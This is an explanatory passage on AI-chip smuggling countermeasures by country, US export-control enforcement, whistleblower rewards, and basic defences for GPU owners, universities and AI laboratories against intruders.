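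Spending on enforcement is small compared with the trade. The United States spent $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025, about 5 per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone, according to figures in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. The article, by an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls for more investigators and for stricter checks on buyers inside the United States, before goods reach customs. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, Senator Warner's office (2026) announced. Rewards could be especially useful because many people handle a large shipment and any of them could report it.

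The best countermeasures differ by country. For Russia, the priority is to find exporters in countries where the trade is legal, as it was in India. North Korea could get what it needs from one Chinese seller with two servers. American inspectors are unlikely to find them, so freezing stolen cryptocurrency before North Korea can spend it is probably more effective. Iran pays so much for each chip that losing any broker is likely to hurt it.

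GPU owners have good reasons to keep intruders out, whether or not a state is behind them, because they face large bills and the loss of their own models and data. Clark advises treating an exposed model server like an exposed database, which means taking it off the open internet, requiring a login and searching the network for forgotten servers. Cloud customers can add spending alerts and keep their GPU limits at zero until they need GPUs. Universities deserve particular help because a laboratory with eight good GPUs may have nobody assigned to monitor them.

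AI laboratories need to watch who is using their models as well as who is copying them. A limit on outgoing data does not stop an intruder who runs the model on the laboratory's own computers, because the answers the intruder takes out look much like the model's normal output.
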